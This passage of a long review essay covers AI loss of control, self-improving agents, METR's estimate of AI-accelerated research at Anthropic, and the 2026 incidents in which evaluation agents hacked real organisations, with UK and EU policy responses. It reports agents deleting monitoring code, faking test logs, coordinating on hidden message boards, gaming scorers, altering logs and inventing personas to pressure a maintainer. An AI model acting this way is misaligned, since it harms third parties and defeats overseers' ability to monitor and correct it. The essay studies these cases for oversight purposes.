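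Delay, by contrast, raises the threshold for acting. If the check takes so long that a shutdown then works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2% and the case for acting becomes marginal. Plans should therefore begin with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. The formula also oversimplifies by putting deaths and money on one scale and assuming that officials can estimate L, which they can hardly do for a new kind of system.

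Under the formula, preparing for the shutdown itself also lowers the threshold for ordering one. If printed schedules and spare stock reduce the shutdown's cost from £20 million to £2 million, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%, and officials can act on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher applies this argument to whole countries, recommending backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine so that leaders will be less afraid to order a shutdown. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar view from economic strategy, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Such preparations would also help in a storm or cyber attack, so they are easy to justify even to people who think loss of control very unlikely.

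At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, false alarms are a much more serious problem. Turning off a country's electricity would kill people, and doing so on a false alarm could be the worst disaster in that country's history. Yet the paper leaves aside detection and verification, and suggests that the response should work even when these are poor. That is reasonable for an automatic cut-off in one data centre, but a plan to shut down a power grid needs a very reliable way of confirming the threat.

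### Copies abroad and systems nobody can stop

An agent with copies in several countries is harder to deal with than the one in the example. If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each copy, and the chances are independent, they have only about a 60% chance of finding all ten copies. One missed copy may be enough to restart the incident. Each country also has its own laws, and its government will form its own view of whether the problem is real. A government might suspect that a rival's request to shut down a data centre is a trick.

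Chatham House (2026), the London institute for international affairs, recommends building links between governments before a crisis, like the Cold War "red phones", and networks of technical experts who already know each other. It also wants officials to plan how they will explain a crisis, to avoid causing panic or blaming the wrong party. A mistaken accusation could be as dangerous as the incident itself, because a government that believes a rival has attacked it may retaliate.

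According to the House of Lords Library, the Center for AI Safety wants countries to set up matching off switches so that they can quickly shut down AI systems that have escaped control. It also wants cloud companies to be liable for such systems running on their computers, which would give them a reason to employ people to spot suspicious rentals. The off switches would require rival states to trust each other a good deal, and a country's enemies could target any switch that can stop its computers.

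All these plans depend on people still being able to stop the system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this and says that no response plan can help once recovery is impossible. The only useful work on such cases is to make sure beforehand that some essential things remain under physical human control. Gruetzemacher's examples include power stations that people can shut down by hand, and autonomous machines whose hardware prevents them from acting without a human's cryptographic authorisation. The idea is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get round.

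Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable and adds that they might deter a hostile system by making its success less certain. This is speculative, since it assumes that the system weighs its chances and is cautious about failing. The political claim is probably too optimistic, because rebuilding the controls of power stations is expensive, and British ministers would have to ask for the money to prevent an event that their own public risk register does not list.

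## AI systems that help build their successors, 2025–2026

An emergency plan soon goes out of date if the systems it covers keep changing. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of building AI, though nobody had built Good's ultraintelligent machine. People use "self-improvement" for several quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What changes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
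| An agent edits its own code | Its tools, instructions and working methods | Which language model it uses, what counts as a good score, and usually how the search for changes works |
| A model writes training data for another | The second model's behaviour | What data to request, how to filter it and when to train |
| A company's AI does much of its research | The next model and the methods for building it | Which projects to pursue, how to share out the computers, and what to release |

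A company's research comes closest to what Good described, but self-editing agents and training data are easier to study because researchers can run controlled experiments on them.

### An agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before it changed its code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with a simple programming agent, a language model inside a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a record of a task it failed, and has it rewrite its own program. The new agent then takes a programming test. If it still works, it joins the archive, and later rounds can build on it even if its score was mediocre.

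After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On another test the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started producing several solutions and choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original, unimproved agent made all the changes. That version did less well, so some of the gain probably came from agents getting better at making changes.

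That is a small but real case of the feedback in Good's argument. However, the language model never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive or how the system chose parents from it. The experiment doesn't show how far such gains would go once an agent has all the tools it can use.

A side experiment is more relevant to control. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and even wrote fake logs of the results. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to correct this itself, so they had the program mark every real tool use and scored agents on whether their claims matched the marks. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that made the marks, although it had been instructed not to.

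The agent disabled the instrument people were using to monitor it, and an automatic check would have approved the result. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, since the system keeps whatever raises the score. Nobody lost control of the agent, which ran in an isolated environment, and the researchers could trace what it had done because they recorded every change.

Later systems leave less to humans. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools during a job. Such an agent has no natural pause between versions when someone could inspect the new one.

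### Safety that wears off with experience

An agent's behavior can also change without any edits to its code if it keeps notes on past jobs and consults them later, as many agents do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested how such notes affect safety by asking a programming agent to write harmful software, first with an empty memory and then after it had collected strategies from its own earlier work. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests at first and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

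In another set-up, the researchers gave several language models a memory of past successes and failures. None behaved unsafely without the memory, but with it they began to take shortcuts that had earned good ratings before. A customer service agent, for example, might offer refunds that nobody had asked for, because refunds had pleased earlier customers. In one experiment, an agent's safety stayed steady for dozens of rounds and then collapsed at round 60, so it would have passed a safety test at round 50.

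An agent that refuses less is, if anything, more obedient to the person giving the orders, so the programming result mainly concerns misuse. The researchers also wrote some of the "experiences" themselves, and an operator can erase an agent's memory much more easily than retrain its model. But the experiments undermine the idea that a safety test certifies an agent permanently. Gumbau Mezquita stated that objection as a theorem about all self-modifying systems, and the experiments show the problem in ordinary ones.

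### Traits that pass through training data

Developers routinely train one model on text that another has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can transfer traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with, for example, cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes names cats when asked about its favourite animal.

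In one of the original experiments, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave malicious answers to almost 10% of harmless questions, compared with below 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

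The effect largely disappears if the two models have different origins, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's special training shifted them by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights shift by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two shifts is

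Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it a little closer. But the overlap may be tiny, and a filtered list of numbers carries much less information than the teacher's exact outputs. The formula explains why the effect is possible but not why it is sometimes so large.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on. If this is right, developers who retrain whole networks have less to worry about. The claim is hard to check for the commercial models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

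The argument about self-improvement assumes that a system with a faulty aim could pass the fault on to its successor. These experiments show one way that could happen that people would not catch by reading the data. They don't show a model doing it on purpose. The researchers planted the traits and could detect them just by questioning the student model.

### How much of the work AI does

Most published figures on AI's contribution to a company's research as a whole come from Anthropic. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The average Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the main codebase,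 up from low single digits in February 2025. One engineer had not written a line of code in five months.

Until about 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their own code. Over the next two years, they also began copying snippets from chatbots. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic dates the final stage, in which models build and train models, as "20XX?", and writes that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived and is not inevitable.

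These figures measure code, and no comparable figures exist for research. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate one from the other, and concluded that an eightfold increase in code means coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided each line is as good and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). That is a big assumption, since AI can easily write three lines where one would do. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

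Self-reports are no more reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even the value estimates may be too high. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

METR tried to update that experiment but judged the new data unreliable (METR, 2026), mainly because many programmers would not take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least. METR thought it likely that AI was now speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. The refusals are a small piece of evidence about passive loss of control, because people who will not work without AI would struggle to take the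 work back from it.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then measured how fast the models themselves were improving instead. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

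Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported roughly that figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and other sources describe the wide range behind it.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
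| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The other assumptions matter more, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make any later increase look bigger.

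METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, AI would have raised it from 1 to 1.8, and other causes would have added the other 0.2. At the low end, if the pace rose to 1.3, AI would have added only 0.24. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas.

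In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

### Who paid, and what the public cannot see

METR took no payment for the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Salvaggio describes the study as commissioned by Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR free use of AI models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making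 models more capable.

METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers make faster progress. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made the study harder to check. METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

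Anthropic had mixed incentives when estimating how much AI was speeding up its research. It was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and investors like fast progress. But a high estimate would put it over a threshold in its own safety policy. In August, it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the estimate just below two and added that the true figure might exceed it.

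There is little sign that METR's expectations shaped its findings. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a pace of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The study is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check its central claim, and it covers only one company.

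### Automated research as a threshold

The safety frameworks that leading developers publish include automated AI research among the triggers for extra precautions. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, AI reached the highest level if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or if it was a research agent better than any human scientist. Google DeepMind's criterion was whether AI had substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates.

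*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions of the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than extra computing power. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it had already done so.

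The study does not strictly settle the matter, because METR compared the new pace with that of 2024–2025, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. The bigger difficulty is the delay before a review appears. In May, METR (2026) had found Anthropic's evidence about its February models too weak to rely on, but agreed that the risk was low because other tests showed a model that could not do research in key areas. METR again rated the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That review appeared sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, and at double the old pace, that is enough time for as much progress as thirty-two weeks used to bring.

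### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would slow down a little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and described steps the company was taking on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that it followed a September essay that had called for a slowdown.

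Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei explains that the time is for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continue, so the delay does not interrupt the research loop.

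As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after a new frontier model is ready before using it for research into greater capabilities. Without a wait, a model could start work on its successor on the first day, and a fault that testers found on the tenth day would already have had ten days to spread. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time between generations. If each generation must wait 14 days before helping with the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, whereas in the explosive version of the growth model, doublings come faster and faster without limit.

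Two weeks is too short to find faults that take longer to appear, like the collapse at round 60, and 26 generations a year would be far too many to inspect properly. The rule is also voluntary and applies to one company. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which creates the competitive pressure Butler described.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but thought it fell well short. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because it expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because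 authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

### Could a year's progress take weeks?

In September 2026 a group of prominent researchers published a white paper giving the strongest public warning so far that Good's intelligence explosion might be near. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They estimated that once AI reaches expert level in research, a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, and that a year's advances might then take weeks. They warned that "the window for action may close" after an explosion begins, and asked for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause such research.

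The same authors called the explosion far from certain, and named shortages of computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns as things that could prevent it. Cotra's rough arithmetic shows how much depends on these. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, then methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

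½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Better methods need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is limited, progress in methods grows with the square root of research labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that four to nine times the labour is needed, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner.

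Both believers and sceptics can cite this result, because it implies that AI was already an enormous help to Anthropic's researchers but that limited hardware had turned a tenfold gain in labour into only a doubling of progress. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold gain in labour would speed up methods about 32 times and total progress about 16 times, so a year's advances would take a little over three weeks. The white paper's scenario could therefore happen with the hardware limit in place, but only if ideas do not get much harder to find and labour really rises a thousandfold. A thousand copies of a researcher would achieve much less than one who works a thousand times faster, because the copies would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

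### Faster coding is not yet self-improvement

Salvaggio doubts that AI systems would be able to build their successors without people. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from training on answers that a program can check, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Salvaggio also compares such a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

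Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The researchers who had submitted the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and at deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

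The lack of variety in AI-written data is also a problem. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare features of the original writing disappeared first, and the output eventually became gibberish. Later work found that mixing in the original human text largely prevents this, so the problem is a reason to keep good data but probably not a barrier to training new models on AI-written text.

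Faster coding is not in itself self-improvement, and METR's finding that people still direct the important work supports that distinction. But this doesn't make the acceleration harmless, because an AI that only carries out other people's ideas can still shorten the time between one model and the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though the detailed analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

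### Which premises now have evidence

It is now fairly clear that machines can help design better machines, as Good claimed. Whether they speed up progress overall is less certain, but METR's study makes it likely that they do for at least one company.

His claim that this would lead to an explosion remains unproved. In the growth model, the speed of progress is proportional to I^r, so it doubles when ability rises by a factor of 2^(1/r). That factor is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and about 1.6 if r is 1.5. A single doubling of speed is therefore compatible with either an explosion or steadily lengthening doubling times, and nobody can say which factor applies without an agreed unit of ability. Several more years of data would help, but there may not be time to collect them.

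Some of the premises about oversight have better support than others. If models improve twice as fast, people have less time to check each version unless they deliberately wait, as Anthropic has begun to do. People plausibly also understand each version less when AI writes most of the code, but none of these studies measured that. The experiments on memory and training data show that faults can appear between tests or pass to a successor unnoticed. In each case, the researchers could still stop the system and examine it, and none of the experiments showed a system resisting correction of a fault.

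## Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 and how governments responded

The faulty agents in those experiments stayed on the researchers' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken into another company's systems, and within two weeks Anthropic and AISI reported their own incidents.

All three organisations had been testing how well AI models could hack. Developers need this information to decide what safeguards a model requires. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure everything a model can do, testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for crime.

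| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | From April | 25–28 July |
| Internet access | Forbidden, but agents got round the controls | Open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Real targets | Hugging Face, an application on the cloud platform Modal, OpenAI itself | Three organisations | A public software project and people connected with it |
| Discovery | Security alert on 19 July | Search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Security alert on 28 July |

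### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a hacking test of 898 tasks ended up inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

During training in May, agents found ways to leave each other messages and to get online. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the managers who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not realize how significant it was. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

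Agents that were stuck on their tasks then began to look for answers elsewhere. They broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data but no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). They also attacked OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. After the alert on 19 July, staff began stopping the test runs. The next day they linked the agents to an intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public, and on 21 July OpenAI announced its involvement.

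METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. They had worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours, but they had read a published description of it and expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so breaking into Hugging Face was unnecessary.

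No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, and now trains models to report an impossible task and stop.

One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assignment, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

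### Anthropic's open connection and AISI's fake identities

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search through 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the company's model Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

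Three versions of Claude reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest took a company's login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and it carried on. A newer version, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public site. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems.

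The newest version scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The agents did not escape from anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people online to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited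 its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. They added that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because an attentive human was the only safeguard.

Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs. It misbehaved in about 21% of the 43 runs it took part in, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence about other settings, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and Anthropic's search found only one break-in per 23,500 runs. At Anthropic's rate, a company that ran 100,000 such tests a day would still have about four break-ins daily.

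### More cases in the autumn

By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover them.

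*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a more farcical case, in which an Anthropic model, asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, told a Philadelphia police site that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The AI critic Gary Marcus relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents, most of them not known to have done any harm (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Such totals depend almost entirely on what a company counts as an incident, so they are a poor guide to the danger.

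### Would ordinary precautions have prevented the incidents?

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 7 September, gave the British government's assessment. The minister pointed out that all the summer's incidents had occurred during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible as set. He concluded that comprehensive monitoring and existing security measures, as the National Cyber Security Centre advises, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

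Good evidence supports this view. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the research model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, had already described the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure.

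The monitoring estimate is probably too favourable, though, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. The monitors might do worse on a new kind of incident. An alert is also useless unless someone understands it, and people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The organisations that neglected these precautions were two of the leading developers and the government's testing institute. Companies with less expertise are unlikely to do better. Narayan also noted that the affected organisations had met their own countries' security standards, but this had not been enough to protect them. Most of the precautions he had in mind were for whoever runs the agents.

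### Loss of control, near miss or security failure

None of the three cases was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people stopped the agents once they understood what was happening. OpenAI does not describe any agent copying its own model elsewhere or resisting shutdown, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by Claude to escape.

Anthropic's incidents were mainly security failures. Someone left a connection open, and Claude did roughly what it was told. The four runs in which Claude continued after recognising a real company are harder to excuse. In AISI's worst case, the attack failed only because a person was careful.

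The OpenAI incident was more than a near miss, because the agents broke in. It was also the case most like an active loss of control. Agents tried to alter logs and disguise their commands, and more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained deliberately false output. The fakes were easy to spot, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, but people rely on the same records. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent had earlier deleted its monitoring code, a small-scale example of a system damaging oversight while pursuing only a score.

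OpenAI failed at the sensing stage of the control loop. Its agents had unapproved internet access, on and off, for nearly eight weeks, but staff began to stop them on the day of the alert. This illustrates Wiener's point that an off switch doesn't help if nobody knows to press it. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), which recalls Wiener's comparison with magic that grants wishes too literally. As Samuel would have insisted, people set the aim, but they had not foreseen what the agents would do to achieve it.

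OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators agreed in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one people get. It would be the last if more capable agents learned to hide such activity, which the agents in this incident mostly did not try to do.

Outsiders still cannot verify much of what happened. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

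### Britain's money and plans

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's statement three days later did not mention a duty to report.

It did say that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money was split. The second programme addresses a gap that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others had pointed out, but it is not yet clear whether the responders will have the power to order a company to stop an agent.

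The British government announced further measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals. It described loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight, which is broader than the definition used here and arguably covers OpenAI's agents. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were also working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Officials thought such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

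The wording on new legal duties was much more tentative. Ministers would "look at" how to identify and report near misses, and "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would make providers of essential services, data centres and IT suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Officials would probably learn more from these reports about the victims of an escaped agent than about the laboratory it came from. A rule on near misses could fill that gap if ministers apply it to developers.

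### AISI's letter and the proposed compact

Concern in Downing Street rose again in November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the main passages.

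They believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they remained "highly uncertain" about this. That uncertainty seems about right. METR's study of Anthropic supports the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, but nobody has measured how fast oversight is improving, so the two rates can't be compared. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is also not evidence that they will fail.

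Burnham read the sentence with the uncertainty in it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office dropped it and had Burnham warning of "a dangerous tipping point". He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
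- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail combines alignment with oversight, and the summer's incidents show why both are needed. OpenAI's staff were able to intervene but could not tell in time that they needed to. The third guardrail currently depends on companies' cooperation. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but British law did not oblige any developer to provide them.

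Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

Burnham based part of his case that day on a cyber attack that had just disrupted the work and pensions ministry. He said AI tools had probably helped the attackers, which would be misuse rather than loss of control. The extra money in the Budget is largely for defences against misuse.

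| British measure | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI biosecurity and agent incident response | £115 million committed |
| Testing frontier AI, cyber defences, protection of schools, hospitals and councils | £500 million in the Budget |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet passed |
| Reporting of AI near misses | Under consideration |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
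| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 |

The government has allocated money for the response, but as of early December it had not enacted any new legal duties for AI developers.

### Brussels asks questions

The incidents are the first real test of the European Commission's existing powers over AI developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that officials were questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

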